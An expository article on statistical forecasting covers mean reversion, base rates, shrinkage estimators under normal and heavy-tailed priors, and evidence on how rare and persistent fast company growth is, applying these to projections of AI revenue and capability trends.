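# Mean reversion priors and compounding outliers in forecasting AI progress

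## What does it mean to expect fast growth to return to normal?

A mean reversion prior is the starting assumption that an unusually high or low growth rate will move back towards a typical one. In statistics, a prior is the probability distribution a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence on a particular case. Someone with this prior who hears that a company's sales tripled last year expects slower growth next year, even without knowing what the company sells. Economists and investors reason this way about company sales and national productivity, and some forecasters now do the same for artificial intelligence.

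The alternative is trend extrapolation, which means assuming that a quantity will keep growing at its past rate. This works badly for most companies but very well for compounding outliers, the rare cases that grow much faster than their peers for many periods and end up at a far higher level.

### Rates and levels

A level is how much of something there is: dollars of sales, number of users. A growth rate is the proportional change in that level per year. Modest-looking differences in rate become enormous differences in level, because each year's growth applies to all the growth before it. Here is what happens to something that starts at 1:

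| Growth per year | Doubling time | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 200% | 7.6 months | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |

On an ordinary chart, the 200% row rises so steeply that the other two look almost flat. Forecasters therefore usually draw growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant rate makes a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher rate. If the line bends towards the horizontal, the growth rate has fallen, though the level may still be rising by more each year than in any earlier year.

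"Returning to normal" describes the growth rate and doesn't determine the level reached. Suppose a company's annual growth fades from 200% to 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%. After those five years, it is almost 13 times its starting size. If growth stays at 200% for two more years before the same fade begins, the company is 81 times its starting size after five years. A forecaster can be right that growth will slow and still miss the level by a factor of six.

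### Luck and pull

Fast growth falls back for two different reasons, and the names for them are confusingly alike.

Regression to the mean comes from selection and luck. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the example, in *Intuitive Prediction*, of firms picked because they did exceptionally well last year. On average, those firms will do somewhat worse this year even if nothing about them has changed, because top performers include a disproportionate number of firms that were lucky. The effect also appears backwards in time, so it doesn't require a causal force. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton found that the sons of tall fathers tend to be shorter than their fathers, and that the fathers of tall sons tend to be shorter than their sons.

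In the sense that matters for forecasting, mean reversion means that something actually slows a company's growth, and a forecaster can look for the cause. A product may run out of new buyers, or rivals may notice the profits and enter the market. Size can also slow growth. *Bayes and Base Rates*, by the Morgan Stanley analysts Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), points out that a company with $1 billion in sales can double in a year far more easily than one with $100 billion.

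Good economists have mistaken regression to the mean for real convergence. In 1933 the statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, in which Horace Secrist had grouped firms by their first-year results and followed the group averages. The averages drew together, which looked like evidence that firms were converging. Hotelling objected that grouping the same firms by their *last* year would make the averages spread apart, as the economist Milton Friedman recounted in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992). In a follow-up letter, Hotelling (1934) showed that if the overall spread of firms never changes and the correlation between one year's result and the next is r, the variance of the group averages shrinks to about r² of its original value. With r at 0.3, it falls to 9%, although the individual firms are as far apart as before. Secrist's study had shown only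 this statistical effect.

Hotelling thought the proper test of convergence was whether the variance among individual firms falls over time. Nearly sixty years later, Friedman applied this test to the claim that productivity in rich countries had converged. The evidence for the claim was a chart of 16 countries in which those furthest behind in 1950 grew fastest up to 1979. When Friedman plotted growth against the 1979 level instead, the countries other than Japan and the United States showed no significant relationship. The claim still held because the spread among individual countries had narrowed, though better record-keeping may explain part of the narrowing before 1940. The answer may be different for a wider set of countries. *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993) argues that growth regressions of this kind can give coefficients of either sign while the distribution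 of incomes stays the same, and its more direct methods pointed to divergence.

Hotelling's test can fail to detect competition pulling firms together, because the overall spread stays constant if new shocks push them apart just as fast. To find out whether something is slowing one particular company or technology, a forecaster has to look at the mechanism.

### Persistence

Persistence is how strongly growth in one period is linked to growth in the next. It is usually given as a correlation between 0, where this year's growth is no help in predicting next year's, and 1, where it predicts next year's exactly. If growth rates vary about as much in both periods, a company's expected distance from the average next year is its distance this year multiplied by the correlation. Suppose a company grows 50% this year while its peers grow 10%, a gap of 40 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3,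 the expected gap next year is 12 points, so if its peers grow 10% again, the company's expected growth is 22%. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected gap is 36 points and the expected growth is 46%.

Expected growth after next year depends on whether the reversion comes from luck or from a pull toward the average. If it is all luck, then on average 12 of the 40 points are a lasting advantage and 28 were chance, so the expected gap is 12 points next year and every year after. Friedman and Simon Kuznets made the same split for people's incomes, into permanent and transitory parts. If instead competition removes seven-tenths of any advantage every year, the expected gap falls from 12 points next year to 3.6 and then to about 1. If growth follows its expected path, after five years the company is 2.7 times its original size in the first case and 1.9 times in the second, against 1.6 for the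 average peer. With a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.3, the company's figures are 6.6 and 5.3.

A correlation between two neighbouring years cannot distinguish pure luck from a steady pull toward the average, but a longer record can. Under pure luck, year one predicts year five as well as it predicts year two, while under a steady pull the correlation weakens from 0.9 between neighbouring years to about 0.66 over four years.

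Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok looked at a broad range of stocks and found no persistence in long-term earnings growth beyond what chance would produce. This is a strong reason to doubt a forecast of many more years of rapid growth for any given company. It is weaker evidence about sales growth, and it is not direct evidence about technologies.

### The outside view

A forecaster who expects growth to return to normal needs a set of comparable cases to judge what normal is. This idea also comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who distinguished two kinds of information in a 1977 report. Singular information is about the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how novels usually sell. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable, and that ignoring the distribution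 is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

Kahneman had made the error himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. He recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other such teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the rest, said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

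Kahneman and Tversky later called the team's way of thinking the inside view, and the question put to Fox the outside view. The past cases chosen for comparison are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them (40% failure, here) is its base rate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) applied the idea to business decisions, arguing that managers forecast too optimistically because they treat each problem as unique and anchor on their plans. Lovallo and two colleagues later tested a remedy by asking private equity investors to estimate the return on a current deal and then recall two similar past deals. According to *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), the estimated return on the current deal averaged almost 30%, while returns on the past deals averaged close to 20%. When allowed to revise, over 80% of the investors whose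 estimate was higher than the past returns lowered it.

Kahneman argues that a well-chosen reference class gives a ballpark estimate, and he regards the accuracy of Fox's figures in his own case as a fluke. Kahneman and Tversky had also acknowledged in 1977 that some questions have hardly any relevant distribution, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Forecasters must also choose which cases count as similar. For a book, the class could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general, and each gives a different base rate.

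To combine the two kinds of information, Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving the intuitive guess towards the class average, and moving it further the less predictable the outcome. They recognised that a forecaster who does this will almost never predict anything exceptional, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many others. A publisher with hundreds of manuscripts can accept this reply, which is reasonable when a missed success and a false alarm do about equal harm. But it is weaker when one missed case matters more than all the false alarms together, and such cases are far more common in some distributions than in others.

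### Heavy tails

In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the physicist Newman uses human heights and city populations to distinguish quantities that have a typical size from quantities that do not. Heights cluster around an average, and the tallest man on record, at 272 cm, was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, at 57 cm. City populations have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution (a bell curve). The largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

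Usage of "heavy-tailed" varies, but the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) gives a strict mathematical definition. A quantity X is light-tailed if the average of exp(tX) is finite for at least one positive number t, meaning that large values become rare quickly enough to offset an exponentially growing weight. Otherwise it is heavy-tailed.

Company sizes are distributed much like city sizes. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) examined all US firms and found roughly a tenth as many firms for every tenfold increase in size. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023), using confidential census data, dispute his exact formula. The curves they found to fit better include the lognormal, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, but it is also heavy-tailed. Compounding tends to produce heavy-tailed distributions. Yearly growth adds up on the logarithmic scale and multiplies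 on the ordinary one, so moderate differences in growth become huge differences in size.

How often extreme growth rates occur also matters for forecasting growth. Mauboussin and Callahan report that about one US public company in a thousand has grown its sales by 55–60% a year over five years. If growth rates followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, effectively no company would grow that fast.

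### Two outside views of AI

In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan compared this with nearly 18,900 five-year records of US public companies that had started at a similar size between 1950 and 2024. None had grown that fast. This comparison is an example of what Kahneman called the outside view, and it implies that fast growth slows.

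A second forecaster plots some measure of AI on a logarithmic scale, sees that it has followed a straight line for years, and extends the line. One such measure is the time horizon tracked by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes half the time. This forecaster also ignores the details of the case and asks what usually happened before. The reference class is the series' own earlier years, in each of which someone could have predicted a slowdown. This is like judging a book by the same author's other books. But Kahneman's team also extrapolated, from the two chapters they had already written, and he counts that as the inside view. A line that has held through many doublings is a better record than two easy chapters, but it is still a single case.

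History gives reason to expect fast growth to slow, and also to expect a trend that has held for years to continue. For AI, these two lessons lead to different forecasts, and how much weight each deserves depends on three things.

An unprecedented outcome is less surprising when the distribution of growth rates has a heavier tail. If growth rates followed a bell curve, OpenAI's projection would be about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, which is effectively impossible. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge that growth rates don't follow a bell curve, and their *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) adds that nothing in the past record makes such growth unachievable.

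How much a fast start should raise a forecast depends on how persistent growth is. If AI revenue behaves like ordinary company earnings, one year of very fast growth is weak evidence about the next. If it behaves more like a series with a correlation of 0.9, most of the lead carries over.

A forecast also depends on what limits or feeds growth in the particular case. About 16% of the world's people had used a generative AI product by the second half of 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach everyone in under three years, so growth in the number of users must slow soon, though revenue per user has no such ceiling. Growth also needs funding. OpenAI's free cash flow in 2025 was about minus $9 billion, and growth at the projected pace will almost certainly require much more capital from outside investors.

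## How far should a base rate pull down an exceptional track record?

Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving estimates towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move once a forecaster has described the distribution of true values across cases (the prior) and the distribution of measurement errors (the noise).

### Bell curves pull every case by the same fraction

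Suppose both distributions are bell curves. The true values have mean M and variance A (the variance is the standard deviation squared), and a measurement x misses its true value by an error with mean zero and variance σ². Bayes' rule weights each possible true value by its prior probability and by how likely it was to produce the measurement. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a third, and its centre is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error:

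estimate = M + B × (x − M), where B = A / (A + σ²)

B is the fraction of a case's measured gap from the average that remains in the estimate. If true values vary as much as the noise does, B is one half. If the noise is much larger, B is close to zero and the case's own record gets little weight. B does not depend on the measurement x, so when B is one half, a case measured at 2 points above average is estimated at 1 point above, and a case measured at 200 points above is estimated at 100 points above.

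*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) illustrates the formula with baseball. Early in the 1970 season, the statistician Carl Morris collected the batting averages (the fraction of turns that end in a hit) of 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times, and tried to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The group's average was .265. Over 45 turns, luck alone would give equally good players averages with a standard deviation of about .066, and the actual standard deviation was about .070. Most of the differences between players were therefore luck, and shrinkage kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from .265.

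Across the group, the total squared error of the shrunken predictions was less than a third of the error from using each player's own average. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) gives the details for all 18 players. Predicting .265 for everyone, which ignores the individual records, also reduced the error by a factor of three compared with the raw averages. All eight players who had started above .265 did worse over the rest of the season. One of them, Johnstone, fell from .333 to .222.

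Charles Stein and his student Willard James had already proved that, with four or more cases and bell-curve noise, shrinking towards the group average gives a lower expected total squared error than using the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The guarantee applies only to the total, so the estimate for a single case can still be worse than its raw measurement.

Roberto Clemente had the highest average of the 18 players, with 18 hits in 45 at-bats, or .400. Shrinkage predicted he would hit .290 for the rest of the season, and he hit .346. The prediction was .056 too low, slightly worse than his raw average, which was .054 too high. Efron named this the Clemente problem. Baseball fans knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an unusually good hitter, but the calculation treated the 18 players as interchangeable. Pericchi and Perez point out that a wider prior doesn't solve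 the problem, because it weakens the pull on ordinary players in the same proportion.

### Tweedie's formula

The fixed fraction is a consequence of assuming that true values follow a bell curve. A more general rule, Tweedie's formula, works for any prior as long as the noise is still a bell curve. It uses m(x), the distribution of measurements across all cases, in which real differences and noise are mixed together:

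estimate = x + σ² × (slope of log m at x)

To prove the formula, let θ be a possible true value. The curve m is the noise curve averaged over all values of θ. The noise curve is a bell curve, so its slope at x is its height times (θ − x)/σ². Averaging over θ makes the slope of m equal to m(x) times (estimate − x)/σ². The slope of log m is the slope of m divided by m, so dividing both sides by m(x) gives the formula.

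Above the average, larger measurements are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula pulls the estimate down, more strongly where m falls more steeply on the logarithmic scale. If the prior is a bell curve, m is a bell curve with variance A + σ², and the slope of its logarithm is −(x − M)/(A + σ²). Putting this slope into the formula gives the fixed fraction again. The slope gets steeper as x rises, so the pull grows without limit.

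Other priors fall differently. When the prior's tail is fatter than the noise's, almost every very large measurement comes from a very large true value, so far from the average m falls at about the same proportional rate as the prior. This makes the pull easy to work out for two common alternatives:

- **Laplace (double-exponential) prior.** The density is proportional to exp(−|θ − M|/b), where b sets the width. It drops by the same proportion with each further point, so the slope of its logarithm is a constant −1/b. The pull is never more than σ²/b, however extreme the case.
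- **Student prior.** The density far out is proportional to 1/d^(ν+1), where d is the distance from the average and ν is a setting called the degrees of freedom. A lower ν means a heavier tail, and ν = 1 is the Cauchy distribution. The slope is −(ν+1)/d, so the pull is about σ²(ν+1)/d, which shrinks towards zero as the case becomes more extreme.

The Laplace distribution is a boundary case, though still light-tailed by the strict definition. Its pull toward the prior mean stops growing as observations become more extreme, but never fades. *A Graphical View of Bayesian Variable Selection* (2012) contrasts the Laplace prior, under which shrinkage persists, with the Cauchy prior, under which it vanishes. In *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026) prove that shrinkage vanishes for a wide class of priors whose tails fall as a power of the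 distance from the center.

The prior doesn't appear in Tweedie's formula, so a statistician with thousands of similar cases can apply it by estimating m, the density of the measurements, directly from the data. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes geneticists using it this way to correct the apparent effects of gene variants, since the variants that look strongest in a study are usually overestimated.

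The slope is hard to estimate for a record-breaking case, because there are few or no other cases nearby. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that any error in the slope also carries into the estimate, multiplied by σ². In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) further object that a slope obtained by smoothing the data may not correspond to any possible prior. They recommend stating a prior with a sharp peak at the average and Cauchy-like tails. For a company growing faster than any in the reference class, the forecaster has to assume a tail with either method, and that assumption largely determines the estimate.

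### Clemente with heavier tails

Pericchi and Perez reran the baseball predictions with several priors. For the normal, Laplace and simple Cauchy priors in the table below, they estimated the prior's centre and width from the 18 players and changed only its shape. For the last two priors in the table, they treated the centre and width as unknown and gave them heavy-tailed priors as well.

| Method | Prediction for Clemente (actual: .346) | Mean squared error, all 18 players (× 1,000) |
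| --- | --- | --- |
| Own average, no shrinkage | .400 | 4.18 |
| Normal prior | .290 | 1.20 |
| Laplace prior | .304 | 1.19 |
| Cauchy prior | .314 | 1.14 |
| Cauchy prior, unknown width (version with lowest error) | .291 | 1.11 |
| Cauchy prior, unknown width (second version) | .309 | 1.12 |

Heavy-tailed priors improved the prediction for Clemente and reduced the total error by up to 7%. With the simple Cauchy prior, the error for Clemente fell by about twice as much as the total error, so the predictions for the other 17 players became slightly worse overall. The method with the lowest total error, however, barely changed Clemente's prediction, at .291, and gained mainly by pulling most of the other players closer to the average. All five priors underestimated Clemente.

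The heavy-tailed models expressed uncertainty better. Three of them, including the simple Cauchy prior, gave 80% prediction intervals wide enough to contain .346, and the normal models did not. But two standard measures of model fit were nearly the same for all the priors and slightly favoured the normal one. Eighteen players in one season are too few to settle whether a normal or a heavy-tailed distribution better describes baseball talent.

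Another argument for heavy tails starts from how much different errors matter. Pericchi and Perez show that a forecaster can keep the normal prior but penalise errors more heavily when the true value lies far from the average. With the right weights (the Cauchy density divided by the normal density), the best estimate is exactly what a Cauchy prior gives under the ordinary squared penalty. Efron had made a similar point informally in his *Rejoinder* (2010), noting that pulling the best of the 18 averages down from .400 to .294 would look much less attractive if they were cure rates of experimental drugs for a terrible disease.

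Someone who fears missing an exceptional case has a good reason to shrink their forecast less toward the base rate. But that forecast then partly reflects how bad they think a miss would be, so it shouldn't be read as the average outcome to expect.

### A company that doubles

The same arithmetic applies to growth. Suppose true annual growth rates have a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 10.6%, roughly as in the sales records of US public companies. A company reports growth of 100%, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so σ² is 100. The reported growth is 93 points above the mean.

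With a normal prior, B is 10.6² / (10.6² + 10²) = 112.36 / 212.36 = 0.529. The estimate is 7 + 0.529 × 93 = 56.2%.

With a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation, b is 10.6 / √2 = 7.5. The pull is 100 / 7.5 = 13.3 points, so the estimate is 86.7%.

With a Student prior with 3 degrees of freedom, the far-tail approximation gives a pull of about 100 × 4 / 93 = 4.3 points, which gives about 96%. Averaging over all possible true values, with the prior's standard deviation set to 10.6%, gives 95.5%.

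So three priors with the same mean and standard deviation give estimates of about 56%, 87% and 96%. The choice matters much less for an unremarkable company, as the same calculation for other reported rates shows:

| Reported growth | Normal prior | Laplace prior | Student prior (3 degrees of freedom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13.9% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 29.8% | 36.7% | 38.0% |
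| 100% | 56.2% | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| 200% | 109.1% | 186.7% | 197.9% |

The heavier-tailed priors lower the estimates more for companies reporting growth of 20% or 30%. A distribution with fatter tails but the same standard deviation has more of its cases close to the average, so a modest lead is more likely to be noise. A forecaster who accepts heavy tails as a reason to believe the company that doubled should therefore be more sceptical of the company that grew by a quarter.

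The normal estimate of 56% also fits neither the base rate nor the report, since it is 4.6 standard deviations above the average company and 4.4 standard errors below the reported figure. Under the normal assumptions, a report of 100% or more has a probability of roughly one in ten billion, so a forecaster who sees one has better reason to doubt those assumptions than to trust the estimate.

### When the measurement should give way

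Statisticians call this situation a conflict between the prior and the data. Philip Dawid (1973) and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) helped build a formal theory of it, and *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of the work. Models made only of bell curves typically produce an estimate between the two sources, even when that estimate contradicts both. Models with heavy tails typically give more weight to one source and, as the conflict becomes more extreme, partly or wholly discount the other.

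In the simple case of one measurement and one true value, when the measurement and the prior conflict sharply, the one with the lighter tail should get more weight. If the prior is heavy-tailed and the measurement noise is a bell curve, an extraordinary true value is the better explanation, because extraordinary cases do occur and errors of 90 points practically never do. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the prior is a bell curve, a large measurement error is the better explanation.

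Swapping the tails in the growth example lowers the estimate from 96% to 12%, even though the reported figure and both standard deviations stay the same. True growth rates now follow a bell curve with mean 7% and standard deviation 10.6%, and the measurement error follows a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 10 points. The same tail rule, with the roles exchanged, puts the estimate only about 4 × 112.36 / 93 = 4.8 points above the 7% average, and the full calculation gives 12%.

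Under these assumptions, a more extreme report can justify a lower estimate. A reported rate of 30% gives an estimate of about 21%, while a reported rate of 100% gives 12%, because 30% could plausibly be real and 100% is almost certainly a mistake.

If both tails are equally heavy, the calculation splits the probability fairly evenly between growth near 100% and growth near 7%, with little in between. The average is then a poor summary, and it makes sense to check the figure next.

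A forecaster can often tell which tail is heavier from how the number was produced. A growth rate calculated from audited annual sales is rarely off by 90 percentage points, but one calculated from a single exceptional month, or from a leaked figure with an unclear definition, might be.

Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, says that discarding the prior assumes that the data are trustworthy and the model of the data is right, which he calls a strong assumption. He finds that even when it holds, a regression with an unknown noise level only partially discards a conflicting Student prior, and some of the prior's influence remains in the uncertainty of the result. Student priors also fail when the forecaster makes them far too narrow. A Student distribution with a tiny width puts nearly all its probability close to the average, so its heavy tail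 cannot correct an overconfident base rate.

### Today's rate and next year's

A longer record justifies less shrinkage. If the company reports 100% growth three years running, the variance of the averaged error falls to a third, assuming that the true rate is constant and the errors are independent. The estimate under the normal prior then rises from 56% to 79%. The independence assumption matters a great deal because one piece of luck can lift several years in a row.

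Polson and Scott (2010), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, searched for firms with lastingly superior returns on assets among 53,038 public companies in 93 countries, with records from 1966 to 2008. They used heavy-tailed priors, which spare truly extreme cases from shrinkage, but very few firms still looked exceptional. When they treated each year as independent evidence, they found at most 1,076 firms with moderately strong evidence of superior performance over five years or more. When they allowed for luck that carries over from year to year, their best estimate was 262, or 0.5% of the firms.

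Better measurement reduces shrinkage too. If we know last year's growth from the accounts to within 2 percentage points, even the normal prior gives an estimate of 7 + 0.966 × 93 = 96.8%, so we don't need a heavy-tailed prior to believe that the company about doubled. Most of the uncertainty about fast-growing companies is about their future growth, which this kind of shrinkage does not address.

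The baseball predictions worked as forecasts because the model holds each player's underlying ability constant through the first 45 turns at bat and afterward. That assumption is reasonable for one season of baseball but much bolder for company growth, so a forecaster has to use other evidence to estimate how persistent growth is.

Over several years, how quickly growth fades can matter more than the choice of prior. If the company's true growth rate is 95.5% today and holds for five more years, the company becomes about 29 times as large. If its lead over the 7% average halves every year, starting next year, the company becomes less than 3 times as large. Starting from the normal prior's estimate of 56%, it becomes about 9 times as large if growth holds and about 2 times as large if growth fades. A forecaster who shrinks the growth rate far too much but expects it to last will therefore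 predict a larger company than one who has today's rate exactly right but expects it to fade this quickly.

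## How rare is extreme growth among companies, and how long does it last?

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed a model of company growth that researchers still use as a benchmark. In the model, a company's size next year is its size this year times a random factor:

size next year = size this year × (1 + ε)

Here ε is the company's growth rate for the year. Gibrat assumed that ε doesn't depend on the company's size, that this year's ε doesn't help predict next year's, and that companies don't affect one another. Economists call the assumption about size Gibrat's law, or the law of proportionate effect.

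Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum, so the logarithm of a company's size follows a random walk. Sums of many independent random numbers tend towards a bell curve, so growth over long periods should be lognormal. If companies all start at about the same time and size, their sizes should be lognormal too, and the variance of log size should rise in proportion to time.

Under these assumptions, lasting fast growth is very rare. If the standard deviation of log growth is 0.3 in a single year, the standard deviation of the yearly average over five years is 0.3/√5, or about 0.13, because good and bad years partly cancel. A forecaster who believed the model would ignore last year's growth and expect every company to return to the average immediately.

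### The tent-shaped distribution

Company sizes have not spread out in the way Gibrat's model implies. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1997), in *Scaling behavior in economics*, examined all publicly traded US manufacturing companies from 1974 to 1993 and found that the size distribution was almost the same in all twenty years. The model leaves out companies entering and leaving the market, which may help explain this stability.

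Growth rates don't follow a bell curve either. The same team reported this in 1996 in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, whose first author was Michael Stanley. They grouped companies of similar size and plotted the distribution of one-year log growth on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. The plot was shaped like a tent, with two nearly straight sides meeting at a sharp peak, as in a Laplace distribution. A bell curve would have looked like a dome whose sides get steadily steeper. In a Laplace distribution, about 175 companies in 100,000 are more than four standard deviations above the average, compared with 3 in a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The actual tails were somewhat fatter than a Laplace distribution's.

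Amaral and colleagues found no clear link between a company's size and its average growth, but the standard deviation of growth fell with size. Across companies with sales from under $1,000 to over $100 billion, it was proportional to size to the power −0.20, so a company ten times as large has a standard deviation about 37% smaller. If large companies were just collections of equal and independent businesses, the power would be −0.5 and a tenfold increase in size would reduce the standard deviation by 68%.

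Gibrat's law may hold among the largest companies. In *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?*, Fujiwara, Di Guilmi and colleagues (2003) used lists of British and French firms above fixed size thresholds, such as €30 million in total assets. They sorted the firms into five size bands that together spanned a factor of 100 and found about the same distribution of growth rates in each, as the law predicts. They conjecture that the law holds only in the upper range, where firm sizes follow a power law, and breaks down among smaller firms. Their data cover only surviving firms that stayed above the threshold, so the largest falls are missing.

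### Companies as bundles of products

*The Growth of Business Firms* (Fu, Pammolli and colleagues, 2005) looked for the source of the fat tails in the growth of individual products. It compared ten years of sales for 189,303 drug products, sold by 7,184 pharmaceutical firms in 21 countries, with data on all US listed firms from 1973 to 2004 and the national output of 195 countries from 1960 to 2004. The distribution of yearly growth had the same general shape for products, firms and countries, with a Laplace-like centre and power-law tails.

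In those tails, the density falls as the inverse cube of log growth, so the chance of exceeding a given log growth falls as its inverse square. Doubling that log growth cuts the chance to about a quarter. A Student distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has tails this heavy. In a Laplace distribution, the same doubling roughly squares an already small probability, so extreme growth becomes rare much faster.

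Fu and colleagues explain the shape by treating a company as a bundle of products. New products appear one at a time, and each has a small chance of belonging to a new company. Otherwise it goes to an existing company, with a probability proportional to the number of products that company already has. Each product's sales rise or fall every year by a random factor, independently of the company's other products.

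In a company with K products, the random factors partly cancel. Its log growth g approximately follows a bell curve with variance V/K, where V depends on how much product sizes and growth rates vary. The population therefore mixes wide bell curves, from companies with one or two products, and narrow ones, from companies with hundreds. Averaging over all the companies gives approximately

density of g = 2V / [√(g² + 2V) × (|g| + √(g² + 2V))²]

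Near zero growth, the density falls in a straight line on each side, forming the peak of the tent. Far from zero, it becomes the power law V/(2g³). Pammolli, Fu and colleagues (2006) write in a short companion paper, *A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates*, that younger and smaller firms with one or a few products make up the tails, while big firms with many products shape the centre.

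The same mechanism explains why large companies' growth varies less, and why the difference is smaller than simple diversification would suggest. If a company had K products of equal size, the standard deviation of its growth rate would fall as K to the power −0.5. Among the pharmaceutical firms, it fell as K to the power −0.28. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a few very large products, whose sales determine most of a company's growth even if it sells hundreds of others. With product sizes as unequal as in their data, a company would need more than 100,000 products before its growth rates followed a bell curve. So the growth of a company with billions of dollars in sales can still vary as much as a small company's if most of the money comes from one product.

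A newer test found that bundling can't be the whole explanation. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) uses more than a million yearly growth rates from 24,233 US public companies between 1961 and 2020. About one time in a thousand, a company's sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150 within a year. The paper tests two related models in which a company's parts vary greatly in size. If these models are right, dividing each company's growth by its own usual volatility should leave a bell curve, especially for large companies.

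The result resembled a bell curve in the middle, where about 90% of the cases lay, but the fat tails remained. About 5% of cases fell outside the bell-shaped region among the smallest companies and about 16% among the largest, although diversification should make extreme cases rarer in large companies. The very largest companies were also more volatile than the rule for size implies. Moran and colleagues suggest that the parts of a large company may share customers, supply chains and a reputation, so that one shock hits them all, but they regard the causes of extreme growth as unsettled.

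### How long fast growth lasts

One extreme year matters far less to a long forecast than several in a row. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) tested for such runs among US listed companies from 1951 to 1998. At the end of each year, they took all the companies with accounts available, about 2,900 on average, and counted how many then beat the median growth rate for one year, two years in a row, and so on. If growth did not persist at all, half would do so for one year, a quarter for two and about 3% for five. The table shows the actual percentages among surviving companies.

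| Years in a row above the median | Expected by chance | Sales | Operating income | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25.0% | 28.8% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Sales growth persists more than chance would predict. On average, 118 of 1,878 surviving companies had above-median sales growth for five years running, twice as many as expected by chance, and 11 of 1,265 did so for ten years, against about one expected. Earnings growth persists little more than chance would predict. Chan and colleagues point out that customers' tastes shift slowly and that a company can keep sales rising by opening stores or cutting prices, but that price cuts also shrink its margins, and competitors tend to erode high profits. Even Microsoft didn't beat the median for earnings growth in all of the last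 ten years of their sample, narrowly missing it in 1994.

The 28.8% in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between one year's sales growth and the next, if growth in the two years follows a joint normal distribution. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) reports a similar estimate, measuring each company's growth against its own average and volatility. Within one standard deviation above the company's average, each extra point of growth predicted about 0.3 points more the next year. Beyond that, the relationship became much flatter and, at the extreme, slightly negative.

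A forecaster who applies a coefficient of 0.3 to a company's year of fastest growth will therefore overestimate its growth the next year. But Larsen-Hallock and colleagues removed each company's average growth, so their result provides little evidence about companies that consistently grow faster than others.

Some companies do seem able to keep growing faster than most. Among companies whose sales growth had beaten the median for five straight years, 63% beat it again the next year, and 13.7% of those that survived beat it for five more years. If each company had kept a 63% chance every year, about 10% would have done so. Among technology companies, 8.5% beat the median for five straight years, compared with 6.3% of all companies.

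But beating the median is a low bar, and the highest growth rates shrink quickly as the period lengthens. In a typical year, the fastest-growing 2% of companies increased their sales by more than 122%. Over five years, the top 2% grew by more than about 41% a year, and over ten years by more than about 28%. Among the largest companies by stock market value, the figures for one, five and ten years were 48%, 28% and 22%.

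These figures probably overstate growth, because the researchers could compute long-run growth only for companies that survived. To check this, they compared companies that lasted ten years with a group that had to last only five. Five-year runs of above-median earnings growth occurred in 3.4% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. They also measured growth per share with dividends reinvested, which raises the rates for companies that pay dividends. A merger paid for with new shares adds less to sales per share than to total sales, so their data contain fewer jumps from acquisitions.

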